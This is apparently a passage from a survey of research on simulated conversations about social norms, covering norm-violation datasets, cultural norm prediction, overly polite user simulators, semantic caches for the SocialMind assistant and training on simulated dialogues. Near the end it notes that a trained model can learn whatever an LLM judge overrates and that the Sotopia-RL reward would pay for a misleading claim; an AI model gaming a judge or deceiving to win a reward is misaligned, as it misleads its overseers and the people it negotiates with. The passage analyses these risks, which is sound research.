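*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Hua, Qu and Haffari also worked on, is a larger collection of 9,258 Chinese dialogues that includes both human and model writing. Its labels give the norm involved, whether a turn keeps or breaks it, how serious the violation is, a better wording and a justification for that wording. An earlier dataset, SocialDial (2023), had 6,433 Chinese dialogues and marked violations in five categories of norm (apology, criticism, greeting, persuasion and request), but did not include better wordings. RENOVI adds thanking and leave-taking to these categories.

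Each dialogue starts from a scenario that sets a place, a relationship, a topic and one or more norms. Fifteen lecturers and students who had passed an exam on the task wrote and labelled 512 of the dialogues. ChatGPT produced the rest in script mode. It first listed ways to break the norm in the given scenario, then wrote a whole dialogue with labels, and finally rewrote the offending turns.

In one human-written example, two classmates eat together and one pays for the other, who is short of money. As they leave, the one who paid quotes a saying about gentlemen and debts and asks for the money back, which breaks a Chinese norm about small expenses between friends. In the reference rewrite, he apologises for leaving early and says that the meal is his treat. This is more polite, but he gives up his money. A rewrite can therefore remove the violation without doing what the speaker wanted,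 and an assistant that gets only the politeness right could lose its user money.

The ChatGPT-generated dialogues in RENOVI have fewer turns than the human ones (9.9 on average against 15.3), but each turn is about a third longer. About 14% of the turns in the human part break a norm, compared with 23% to 28% in the synthetic part. The synthetic figure is a range because the published counts are slightly inconsistent. Criticism makes up 24% of the synthetic norm labels, more than twice its share in the human part.

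Zhan and colleagues took 200 human and 200 synthetic dialogues with similar scenarios, used a language model to represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and plotted the results on a plane. The synthetic dialogues clustered together, while the human ones were scattered. Such plots distort distances, so this one can't measure how much variety the synthetic dialogues lack. The rewritten sentences from the two sources overlapped, however, so ChatGPT's rewrites resembled human ones more than its dialogues did.

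In a separate evaluation, Zhan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 100 norm-breaking turns from the human part that people had also rewritten. Six annotators judged that the human rewrites solved the problem in 96% of cases and ChatGPT's in 87%, which means ChatGPT failed about three times as often.

The labels were less reliable. Two inspectors checked all 512 human dialogues and a sample of 500 synthetic ones. They disagreed on the labels in 97 of the human dialogues (19%) and 186 of the synthetic ones (37%), and a chief annotator settled these cases. Nobody reviewed the other 8,246 synthetic dialogues. If the same rate holds, inspectors would disagree on the labels in about 3,000 of them.

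### What a classifier learned from RENOVI

To test whether the synthetic dialogues were useful, Zhan and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, to recognise which category of norm a turn involves. They tested it on human-written dialogues held back from training. It reached an F1 of 51.8 when trained on about 300 human dialogues, but only 39.6 when trained on all 8,746 synthetic ones. Training on both raised the score to 60.6.

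This gain came from finding more cases. The classifier found 81% of true cases, up from 53%, but the share of its labels that were right fell from 51% to 48%. The synthetic data here would help a developer who wants to miss as few cases as possible, but not one who wants to avoid false alarms.

The source of the data hardly mattered for the simpler task of detecting whether a turn breaks a norm at all. RoBERTa scored 66.3 with human dialogues and 65.6 with synthetic ones. BERT, an older model, scored 59.3 with human dialogues, 58.8 with synthetic ones and 69.7 with both. The most likely reason for the contrast is that ChatGPT got the proportions of the categories wrong but made its violations recognisable as violations. Mixing the data did not always help. BERT was slightly worse at judging how serious a violation is with both kinds of data (70.9) than with human data alone (71.8).

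Trained writers invented the human dialogues that Zhan and colleagues call "real data". For each dialogue, they received a scenario and wrote at least eight turns, including at least one that had to keep or break a norm. A good test score therefore means that the classifier recognises rudeness as these writers imagine it. Rudeness in recorded conversations could be vaguer, or consist of something one speaker leaves out, and the experiment does not show whether the classifier would detect it.

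### Starting from the norm or from the quarrel

ChatGPT received the norm for each RENOVI dialogue in advance. *NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) also starts from norms, for Chinese and American culture. The Chinese norms came from a Linguistic Data Consortium list in ten categories, such as apologies, requests and replies to compliments. ChatGPT extended the list and then wrote American counterparts. People with at least ten years' experience of each culture corrected the results, which left 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. For each norm, ChatGPT generated places and relationships where it might matter, expanded these into situations, and wrote dialogues that keep or break the norm, 4,231 in all. Because the American list was based on the Chinese one, the two cultures are easy to compare, but the American list probably omits norms that have no Chinese equivalent.

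Readers rated the dialogues for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's English dialogues scored 4.41, and dialogues that native speakers wrote for the same situations scored 4.15. In Chinese, ChatGPT scored 3.78 and the native speakers 4.50. Chinese transcripts from television shows, video blogs and similar material scored lowest of all, at 3.69. Since readers found this recorded talk less natural than invented dialogue, a high naturalness rating is poor evidence that a dialogue resembles real conversation.

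ChatGPT also labelled every turn as keeping the norm, breaking it or unrelated to it. Two annotators checked 200 dialogues in each language. ChatGPT had found 86% of the violations in Chinese and 99% in English, but only 54% of the turns it marked as violations in Chinese and 51% in English were correct. Many of the others only led up to the violation that followed. An assistant trained on these labels without correction would interrupt its user about twice as often as it should.

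Wu and Goldwasser object that dialogues written only to break a given norm sound forced, so they built their dataset, NormHint, by starting with characters instead of norms. GPT-4 generated 406 pairs of characters in 20 kinds of relationship, with ages, personalities and a shared history, and then everyday situations likely to cause conflict. Only after writing the dialogue did it explain what went wrong and which norms the speakers had broken.

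By default, the model ended its arguments too happily, with a readiness to agree that also appears in scripted bargaining. Wu and Goldwasser therefore specified how each conversation should develop, for instance from a cautious start to an intense fight. They allowed swearing and banned stock phrases such as "agree to disagree". Even so, in the published excerpt of one dialogue, a 15-year-old who is fighting his mother for three bags of chips ends up asking for vegetable chips.

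The 1,897 dialogues scored 4.11 out of 5 for naturalness, and annotators accepted 41 of 50 violations that GPT-4 had identified (82%). This figure is hard to compare with the much lower precision of Li and colleagues' labels, because GPT-4 had to name only violations that clearly damaged the conversation, while ChatGPT had to label every turn. Wu and Goldwasser also did not measure how many violations GPT-4 missed.

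Wu and Goldwasser also had GPT-4 rewrite the offending remarks with as few changes as possible. Of 30 rewrites, 26 kept the speaker's message and removed the violation, a stricter standard than RENOVI's. GPT-4 then wrote new endings that continued from the first rewritten remark, and rated escalation at 2.00 on average, down from 3.49 in the original conversations. They take this as a sign that the intervention works. But the prompt for the original conversations called for escalation and the prompt for the new endings did not, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop is due to the rewritten remark.

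In both designs, a model judges its own output. Starting with the norm makes the label reliable for the dialogue as a whole, but the scene may be artificial. If the quarrel comes first, the conversation has a reason to go wrong, but the norms are only those GPT-4 generates. Its list for families and colleagues (keep a supportive tone, respect personal space, avoid accusatory language) resembles a counsellor's advice.

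### Repair that always succeeds

In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) added conversations in which a speaker breaks a norm and then makes up for it. They used GPT-4.1 to write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of these the speakers keep a norm, in a third a speaker breaks one, and in a third a speaker breaks one and then makes up for it.

The most common order of repair was explanation, apology, compensation in English; apology, explanation, compensation in Chinese; and empathy, apology, explanation in Korean. Each order accounts for only about a third of the dialogues in its language. Hong and colleagues consider these differences culturally meaningful, and they may be right, but they did not compare them with recorded apologies. The similarities are more striking, with the offender apologising in 93% to 99% of the repair dialogues across the languages and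 joking about the matter in no more than 13%. The dialogues contain repairs because the developers asked for them. A person who has been rude may instead change the subject, blame the other person or never notice, and these dialogues give a model few examples of that to learn from.

Dialogues in which the violation goes unrepaired got lower marks for naturalness. Chinese readers gave them 3.1 out of 5, against 4.6 for those that keep the norm, and GPT-4o gave the English ones 3.4 against 4.9. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower marks to the improper behaviour these dialogues are supposed to show. They may be right, but then the score can't be used to distinguish a convincing portrayal of a rude person from an unconvincing one. A filter that removes dialogues with low marks would first remove the rude ones, which the simulations were meant to supply.

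### Which cultures the models get right

Models predict the everyday norms of the United States well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that their estimates of how acceptable a behaviour is to people in general are more accurate than those of nearly any individual person.

This does not carry over to differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 kinds of behaviour in 10 situations each. It compared the average ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings. The models were also poor at telling which societies are stricter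 about a given behaviour. Their estimates had an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Guidebooks, for example, warn travellers about kissing in public but seldom explain when it is rude to read in company. This is a problem for developers of simulated dialogue because most conversations involve norms about ordinary behaviour.

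Writing the prompt in the local language helped a little, but it did not help any of the four models distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia, two countries where the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no country, three of the four models gave answers closest to how they portrayed the United States. A developer who asks for the same quarrel in five countries will therefore probably get versions that are too similar to each other and somewhat American.

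Simulated conversations can also get the language wrong. Before revision, GPT-4.1's Korean scenes in *NormGenesis* contained sudden changes in formality and wrong honorifics, the forms that mark rank and closeness. In an example from an older method, a friend responds to an apology with a preachy remark about taking more care next time. Hong and colleagues had the model revise each scene using a few examples that experts had corrected, which raised the language rating from 3.6 to 4.9 out of 5 in both Korean and Chinese. The method needs only a few examples, but someone who knows the culture has to supply them.

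Some customs are hard to capture in a prompt. In the Persian courtesy of *taarof*, a shopkeeper may refuse payment that he expects to receive. *We Politely Insist* (2025) describes each case by the place, the roles of both speakers, the background and the opening remark, because the proper response depends on all of them. Persian speakers learn *taarof* through years of practice and rarely as a set of rules, so a pipeline that begins with a list of norms has no good way to include it.

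Naming the norm and the country can also produce stereotypes. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) used Gemini 3.7 Flash to write 1,264 scenarios based on norms that people had collected for China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Evaluators from each culture each read 20 scenarios from their own country. They found 96% of them acceptable and plausible and 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the few objections concerned the roles of Japanese women. Japanese scenarios made up a fifth of the sample but 28% of the full set, so stereotypes may be somewhat more common in the full set.

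These ratings are encouraging, and they show that human-sourced norms can help a model distinguish five countries it would otherwise make too alike. But they cover only the scenarios, not the conversations that follow. In the conversations, Liu and colleagues instruct the local character to grant the visitor's request only if the visitor observes the norm. This is a sensible way to test whether a model learns from rejection, but it is stricter than real social life, where plenty of hosts will help a guest who has forgotten to take off his shoes. Other developers have tried to train cultural knowledge into the model itself with surveys and stories.

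### Polite models in rude roles

By 2025, outright refusal was no longer much of an obstacle to generating norm violations described in a prompt. Refusal had never been universal. ChatGPT wrote English violations for Li and colleagues in 2023, though these concerned milder matters than Hua and colleagues' insults, such as how to respond to a compliment. GPT-4.1 produced 1,200 English dialogues with unrepaired violations for *NormGenesis*, and GPT-4o rated their social propriety at 1.2 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score.

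Without such a prompt, simulated people remain too polite. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns, in conversations otherwise similar in length and form. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers also make fewer accusations, while real ones say things like "This is ridiculous". *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) calls the pattern a "Utopian Tendency" and finds that real customers write more bluntly, especially about failed deliveries and poor service.

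Developers can partly counter this with instructions. The prompts in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tell the model that real people do not say "I understand" or apologise for the confusion. *Lost in Simulation* found that asking the model to be less polite reduced the mismatch with real users for the groups it had simulated worst.

Getting models to act selfishly is harder than getting them to act rudely. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models and model variants play 800 fictional characters from novels, in four equal groups from moral paragons to villains. Other models compared each performance with the character's traits and deducted points for every inconsistency. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline occurs between flawed people and egoists. That part of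 the scale matters for everyday dialogue because negotiations involve people who care only about their own side far more often than they involve villains.

The models were better at writing open hostility than deceit. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and shoving, while GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a guarded exchange in which each side tests the other. Yi and colleagues attribute the weakness to safety training, which they think penalises deceptive language more than plain aggression. Letting the models reason before they answered did not help. Scores for villains ranged from 2.33 to 2.96 depending on the model, a wider gap than the average one between paragons and villains. Because models did the scoring, some of these differences could reflect how the judging models rate villainy,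 but readers can see the difference in the queen scene for themselves.

Hua and colleagues list both insults and dishonesty as violations. If a model writes insults more readily than lies, a set of simulated negotiations that break social norms will contain too many insults and too few lies. An assistant trained on it would watch for insults and miss the deception that leads its user to sign a bad contract.

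Making all simulated customers ruder does not solve the problem either. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) argues that they fail to lose interest in the particular cases where the real customer did, which is a different fault from simply being too nice. Instructing them to be less polite, or making a random four in ten turns offensive, can bring their average behaviour closer to that of real people and still make the wrong customers angry. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) takes a more promising approach and bases its difficult users on marketing research about real ones, including customers who become abusive, make illegitimate complaints, retaliate or demand constant attention. This gives developers realistic kinds of bad behaviour to simulate, but they still need records from the business they are simulating to learn how often each kind occurs and what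 provokes it.

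## Filling a response cache with simulated conversations

Developers can also use simulated conversations without training a model on them, by storing the answers in a semantic cache. When a query arrives, a small neural network called an *embedding model* turns it into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cache compares this list with those of the queries it already holds, which are its *keys*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

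sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists, seen as arrows, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. If the value for the most similar key reaches a threshold, the program returns the answer stored with that key. Otherwise it calls the language model and stores the new answer (*Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, 2025). *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which share no words but should get the same answer.

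GPTCache, an open-source program from 2023, works this way with one threshold for all queries, and later studies often use it for comparison. Its main weakness is that it sometimes returns an answer to a different question. *MeanCache* (2024) reports a test with 700 queries that repeated nothing in the cache, in which GPTCache returned a stored answer for 233 of them. A higher threshold prevents some of these false hits but also loses some correct ones. *InstCache* (2024) reports GPTCache hit rates of 22.0% at a threshold of 0.90 and 17.7% at 0.95, and a second language model judged some of the matches wrong.

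### The same remark from a friend and from a professor

A friend at lunch and a professor in the office might both ask, "How's the paper coming along?" A joke about how little is done would be fine for the friend, but a short summary and a date would be better for the professor. Because the words are identical, their similarity is 1, and even the strictest threshold treats the two questions as the same query. The cache needs information about the situation to distinguish them.

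Yang and colleagues designed a cache of this kind for SocialMind, which shows its advice on augmented-reality glasses as a few bullet points and an example sentence. In their survey of 60 people, more than 60% reported feeling awkward with superiors or professors, and 90% wanted suggestions to appear instantly. SocialMind describes a situation by four social factors, which follow the labels in SocialDial:

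- type of speech act, which the developers call "social norm" (greeting, request, apology or persuasion)
- relation (peers, elder and junior, mentor and mentee, or student and professor)
- formality (formal or informal)
- location (office, open area, restaurant or conference break)

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 128 combinations, and the cache keeps the entries for each one in a separate group.

### How a simulated remark becomes a cache entry

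To fill the cache, the developers give two LLM agents a profile each and a value for every factor. One agent plays the user and the other the conversational partner, and both must keep their remarks to two or three sentences. At each turn, the program gives the partner a random piece of body language, such as frowning or standing too close. SocialMind then writes a suggestion for the user. The cache stores this suggestion with the partner's utterance as its key, in a group determined by the four factors. Yang and colleagues cite NegotiationArena, in which models bargain with each other, as support for this kind of role-play.

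In a real conversation, the system goes through these steps:

1. It works out the social factors from the user's description of the occasion. If there is none, it compares the camera image with stored pictures of places to find the location.
2. It selects the matching group of entries. If it knows only some of the factors, it merges all the groups that partly match.
3. It compares the partner's remark with the keys in that group and shows the stored suggestion if the similarity is at least 0.95.
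4. If no key is similar enough, a language model writes a new suggestion.
5. It adds the remark and the suggestion to the cache, which gradually fills with real conversations.

Merging groups can undo the benefit of separating them. When the camera supplies only the location, the system merges the 32 combinations that share it, so it again searches the same cache whether the user is talking to a friend or a professor in a restaurant. The speech act is also hard to specify in advance because the user gives the description before the conversation, which may begin with a greeting and turn into a request.

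Stored suggestions can also be wrong for a new partner. SocialMind tailors its advice to both people's interests and to the partner's body language, but the lookup uses only the four factors and the words. In one published example, a student's suggested line to a professor includes "I heard you work on smart health systems", which would not suit a professor of medieval history. A stored tip to step back is equally wrong if the new partner is standing at a comfortable distance. Yang and colleagues do not describe any step that removes such details before storage, so a general remark can retrieve advice meant for someone else even when the speech act, relation, formality and location all match.

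### Hit rate and delay

With 200 entries and the threshold of 0.95, the cache answered 36.3% of queries. That is only about 1.6 entries per combination of factors if they are spread evenly. A hit took 50 milliseconds on average and a model call took 2.8 seconds. If *h* is the hit rate, the expected delay in seconds is

0.05*h* + 2.8(1 − *h*) = 2.8 − 2.75*h*

For *h* = 0.363, the average delay is 1.80 seconds, or 1.83 if a miss must also wait for the failed lookup. The cache cuts the average delay by about 36%, but almost two thirds of suggestions still take about 2.8 seconds. An average below one second would require a hit rate of at least 65%.

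SocialMind also saves time by sending the unfinished utterance to the language model every two seconds. The model infers the partner's likely meaning and starts on a suggestion, which makes the cache less important. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes SocialMind as either retrieving a cached suggestion or starting the model before the utterance ends. Suggestions can be up to 70 words long, which would take 21 seconds to read at the developers' assumed speed of 200 words a minute. For a suggestion of that length, shortening the advice matters more than saving 2.75 seconds.

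The cache also saved a smaller share of tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) than its hit rate would suggest. With 300 entries, it saved 26.8% of input tokens and 31.4% of output tokens, but its hit rate should have been at least 36.3%, since the hit rate rises with cache size. The queries it answered must therefore have needed fewer tokens than average, most likely because many came early in a conversation, when the model has little earlier dialogue to read. If so, the cache helps mostly with greetings and small talk, and less with later turns, where people may need advice more.

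### What the tests measured

Yang and colleagues report that grouping by social factors made the cache 4.6% more accurate than GPTCache. They filled the cache with 80% of their simulated conversations and tested it on the other 20%, counting an answer as accurate if its social-factor labels matched those of the query. A cache that searches only among entries with the right labels has an obvious advantage in this test. The result shows that grouping helps the cache find answers with matching labels. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the advice was good, so the result does not show that users get better suggestions.

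The test conversations also came from the same simulation as the stored ones, which probably inflates the hit rate because simulated partners repeat each other. Yang and colleagues print three conversations set at a conference, each with a different assistant. In all three, the user greets a professor and asks how they are enjoying the conference, and the professor is "really enjoying it" and asks the same in return. Real professors would sometimes answer differently. The developers do not report a hit rate for real conversations.

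For most of the other results, GPT-4o scored the suggestions from 1 to 100. For the headline figure of 38.3% higher engagement, it assessed whether the suggestions took the partner's background and interests into account, rather than how interested the partner was in talking. SocialMind receives this information when it is available, while the baselines only received the conversation. SocialMind also scored 61.7% higher for using nonverbal cues, which the baselines could not see. These scores show that SocialMind uses the extra information, but they are little evidence of whether a person would enjoy the conversation more.

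In the user study, twenty people wore the glasses while talking to a partner and then answered six questions. Nearly 70% were satisfied with the suggestions, over 90% found the delay acceptable, and about 95% were willing to use the system. But nobody used a version without the cache, and the paper does not report how many suggestions came from it. Participants may have found the delay acceptable mainly because the model had begun working before their partner finished speaking. About 80% were willing to talk to someone wearing such glasses, fewer than were willing to wear them. The study did not ask the partners about their experience, which matters for social advice.

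### When real partners talk differently

If real people phrase things differently from simulated partners, most of their remarks will be too far from any key in the cache to match. This is fairly harmless, because the system then calls the model. But at a hit rate of 10% instead of 36.3%, the expected delay would be 2.5 seconds, and the developer would have gained little from generating the conversations.

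Wrong advice is worse, and it can happen even when the words match closely. A partner who says "That sounds good, let me think about it" may be politely refusing a request or seriously considering an offer. SocialMind compares only the latest remark, so the similarity is the same in both cases. If simulated partners nearly always mean yes, as the agreeable characters in scripted bargaining did, the stored suggestion will be to arrange the next step. The user then presses someone who was trying to decline. A higher similarity threshold cannot prevent this because the stored advice itself is wrong.

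Thresholds also transfer poorly between kinds of text. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, ran GPTCache with a threshold of 0.97 on five streams of queries. The cache answered 66% of the queries in a stream of chat prompts but only 0.3% in a mixture of several datasets. They also tested a threshold calibrated on the first tenth of each stream to keep wrong answers below 1% of queries. When the topics changed partway through a stream, the error rate reached 11% to 13%. A developer who sets a threshold on simulated conversations risks a similar change when real people use the system.

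SocialMind partly corrects for this by adding real remarks as people use it. But a language model writes the suggestions for these too, and nobody checks them before the cache reuses them. If the cache stores simulated and real remarks together, a bad early entry can also stop the system from generating a better one, since every close match returns the old suggestion.

### Caches with a limit on errors

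A developer can set a maximum error rate for the answers users get, instead of a similarity threshold. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026) built the first semantic cache that guarantees this limit. It learns a separate rule for each stored entry, because the similarity needed for a correct answer may differ between questions. They report up to 12.5 times as many cache hits as earlier methods and error rates up to 26 times lower.

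The rule is easiest to see in simplified form. Let δ be the permitted error rate and α a cautious estimate of the chance that the stored answer is right for the new query. vCache returns the stored answer with probability δ/(1 − α), or always if this is more than 1. The chance that the user gets a wrong answer is then at most

(1 − α) × δ/(1 − α) = δ

With a limit of 1% and an α of 95%, the cache returns the stored answer in one in five cases. In the other four, it calls the model and compares the new answer with the stored one, which improves the estimate.

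As Cui and colleagues point out, vCache cannot return an entry until it has compared that entry with at least four real queries. For a cache of 200 simulated entries, that means at least 800 model calls, and more in practice because some entries match often and others hardly ever. In three public query streams, between 33% and 64% of vCache's decisions concerned entries with too few comparisons. Under this rule, even if developers filled a cache in advance so that it would work on the first day, it would return nothing at first.

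Cui and colleagues reduce the problem in their own system, Surplus, by letting paraphrases share evidence. It answered 40% more queries from the cache than vCache on these streams. Surplus also sends a random share φ of its intended hits to the model as a check. If *A* of the checked answers turn out wrong, it estimates that users have received

*A* × (1 − φ)/φ

wrong answers. With φ = 5%, each error it finds stands for 19 that reached users. When the estimate gets ahead of the permitted number, Surplus becomes stricter. It kept to the limit in all 15 combinations of stream and limit, including those where the topics changed. A system with simulated entries needs this kind of continuing check, because nobody can know beforehand how far real conversations will differ.

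*MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but learns a better measure of similarity, which compares prompts piece by piece. In tests by Cui and colleagues on web searches with a limit of 1%, MVR-cache raised the hit rate from 3.01% to 3.17%, while Surplus, in its own code, raised it from 2.87% to 5.95%. On that stream, at least, how the cache used its evidence mattered more than how it measured similarity.

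These guarantees are weaker than they sound because the error limit applies to all queries, including those that go to the model. If the limit is 1% and the hit rate is 7%, as many as one in seven cached answers could be wrong. Someone reading a cached suggestion on their glasses would want to know the error rate among cached answers.

"Wrong" also means only that the cached answer differs from what the model would have said. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested its own version of vCache on tasks where the model was correct only 8% to 38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cached answers were incorrect, because the cache repeated the model's mistakes. Social advice makes the comparison even harder, since two different suggestions can both be good. A developer would need a judge to decide whether the cached suggestion still fits, and the hit rate depends on which judge they use. When Cui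 and colleagues replaced a small judging model with a larger and stricter one, the hit rates of both Surplus and vCache fell to between 44% and 62% of their earlier values.

Checking answers before storing them avoids some of this. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache with two parts. The first contains answers that a larger model or human reviewers have prepared for frequent questions from real logs. The second collects ordinary answers during use. When a query falls just short of the threshold for a prepared answer, a language model checks whether that answer would have been acceptable, in the background so that the user doesn't wait. If so, the next person who asks something similar gets it.

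In simulations on two public datasets, this raised the share of queries that received a prepared answer by 136% for chat and 290% for web searches. The overall hit rate stayed the same, so the answers improved in quality but not in speed. The simulations used the datasets' labels in place of a judge, which assumes the judge makes no mistakes. In a separate check on 100 borderline pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99.

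A developer of a social assistant has no logs at first, but could still have people review the simulated suggestions. Reviewing 200 entries would take perhaps a day. Reviewers could remove personal details, delete advice that depends on unseen cues such as a frown, and mark remarks such as "let me think about it" as too ambiguous to store. The background judge would need the social factors and the previous turns as well as the remark, or it would approve the same mistakes.

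### Synthetic paraphrases for the embedding model

Language models can also generate examples of which questions a cache should and should not match. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025) took real medical questions and had an LLM write paraphrases of each one, along with related questions that had a different meaning. One original question was about the symptoms of early diabetes, and the related question was about health risks in children with type 1 diabetes. The researchers then trained a small embedding model to place the paraphrases close together and the related questions further apart.

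Training on the synthetic pairs raised precision (the share of claimed matches that are correct) from 0.78 to 0.87 on real pairs of medical questions, and the model also found slightly more of the true matches. Training on 2,438 real labelled pairs raised precision to 0.92, so the synthetic pairs gave about two thirds of that improvement without anyone labelling the questions. This is good evidence that the synthetic pairs are useful, because the test pairs were real. The method also depends less on realistic simulation than SocialMind's does, since the LLM only varies questions that people have asked.

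More synthetic data eventually stopped helping. Baral and colleagues trained *rerankers*, models that rescore the candidates a cache has found, on about 1 million pairs and then on 40 million. Most of the additional pairs were machine-made paraphrases. The researchers measured average precision over all possible hit rates, from a cache that answers almost nothing to one that answers everything. This score fell from 0.353 to 0.330 with one training method and from 0.290 to 0.171 with another. The second method had done very well in the standard offline test, where its first version scored 0.816. That test measures whether a model ranks true matches above false ones, but a cache also needs one fixed score threshold to separate the two. Baral and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the amount of data.

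For social advice, the useful near misses would be identical remarks in different situations, such as the same question from a professor and from a friend. An embedding model that reads only the remark cannot tell these apart, however many examples it is trained on. The developer would have to include the speakers' relationship and the previous turns in the text, or keep separate cache groups as SocialMind does. Each group could also have its own threshold, as in the category-based caches that Cui and colleagues describe, so that the system requires a closer match before reusing advice on how to talk to a boss.

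### Answers prepared before the question

SocialMind's simulated cache is one example of doing heavy computation before anyone asks a question. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* (2025) proposes using a powerful model to generate likely questions and complete answers in advance, so that a small device without a graphics processor can look them up. This would suit glasses with little computing power. *PerCache* (2026) similarly predicts what a phone user will ask and fills the cache beforehand, though the developer has to choose a fixed number of predictions.

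This works better when the question is more predictable. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) had models think about a document or problem before receiving the question, and found that this helped most when the question was easy to guess from the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that models then need about a fifth of the computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. When several questions share a context, the average cost per question falls by a factor of 2.5.

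The first remarks in a conversation are easy to predict, but later ones are harder because they depend on everything said before. If each reply could plausibly go three ways, five turns produce 3⁵ = 243 possible paths. A developer could make prediction easier by simulating a particular meeting shortly before it happens, using what the user already knows about the other person. For a meeting with a professor, the stored suggestions would then at least concern the right person, though the simulated professor might still be more talkative and agreeable than the real one.

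Real queries remain the best guide to what people will ask next. In *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026), a nightly job prepares answers to expected questions about a company's data and reruns the previous day's 50 most frequent queries. Once SocialMind has users, it could similarly replace simulated openings with ones that people actually use, but it would then have to store what the wearer's conversational partners said. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 88.3% of respondents were willing to talk to someone with such an assistant, but only 63.3% would continue after learning that it might capture images of them.

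## Training models on simulated conversations

Developers can train a model on simulated conversations in three main ways. In *imitation*, the simplest, the developer starts with finished dialogues, removes the poor ones, and trains the model to produce remarks like those that remain. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer provides scenes, a conversation partner, and a scoring method. The model writes its own remarks, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that score well. In *self-play*, the model takes every role itself, so it needs no separate partner.

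The scores usually come from an LLM judge, a language model that rates conversations in place of people. A model can therefore learn to produce whatever the judge overrates rather than to talk well. Human raters can detect this, but few studies also have people talk to the trained model.

### Imitating well-rated dialogues

*SOTOPIA-π* is an early example of imitation. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenes with goals, ten pairs of characters acted out each scene, and GPT-4 rated how well each character reached its goal. A fixed cut-off score had not worked for both easy and hard scenes, so the developers kept a share of the dialogues instead.

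They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on single turns from these dialogues, much as in the fine-tuning on scripts. The usual objective for such training is to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Here *s* is what the character could see when it acted, *a* is its next remark or action, and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to *a*. The sum runs over all selected turns and weights them equally, whether a turn persuaded the partner or merely occurred in a conversation that ended well.

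The developers first trained the model to imitate conversations between GPT-4 agents. They then had it talk to a copy of itself and trained it on the best of those conversations. Across SOTOPIA's 90 scenes, its goal score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.07 to 7.62 out of 10, the same score as the GPT-4 agent it had imitated.

On the 14 hardest scenes, people also rated the conversations. GPT-4 rated the trained model and the GPT-4 agent almost equally, at 5.71 and 5.89, while the human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 agent by 0.64. It probably overrated the trained model more because it had also selected that model's training dialogues. If GPT-4 overrates a certain kind of conversation, more of that kind passes the filter, and the trained model learns to produce it.

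The raters scored the trained model about two points higher than the untrained one for believability and for its effect on the relationship. But they only read transcripts, and the model's partner in those conversations was GPT-3.5.

A model trained to imitate GPT-4 can still use more toxic language than GPT-4 does. Each model had nine conversations in a scene where one character wanted to injure a third person. The GPT-4 agent used 0.3 toxic words on average, while the model trained only to imitate GPT-4 used 7.5, more than before training. After the second stage of training, the average was 0.9. One scene is not enough to explain these differences, but developers can't assume that a model trained on polite dialogues will stay polite in a scene that invites toxic language.

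### A score for every remark

A score for a whole conversation tells the model little about which remarks were good. A seller might lose a sale through one careless threat after nine sensible offers. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judge how much every remark had contributed. The reward for the remark at turn *t* is

r_t = G × A_t

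where *G* is the goal score of the conversation, from 0 to 10, and *A_t* is the remark's contribution, from 0 to 1. In a conversation that scored 8, a remark with a contribution of 0.5 earns 4. In one that scored 2, even the best remark earns only 2. A misleading claim that secures a good price earns a high reward under this formula, since it did contribute to the result.

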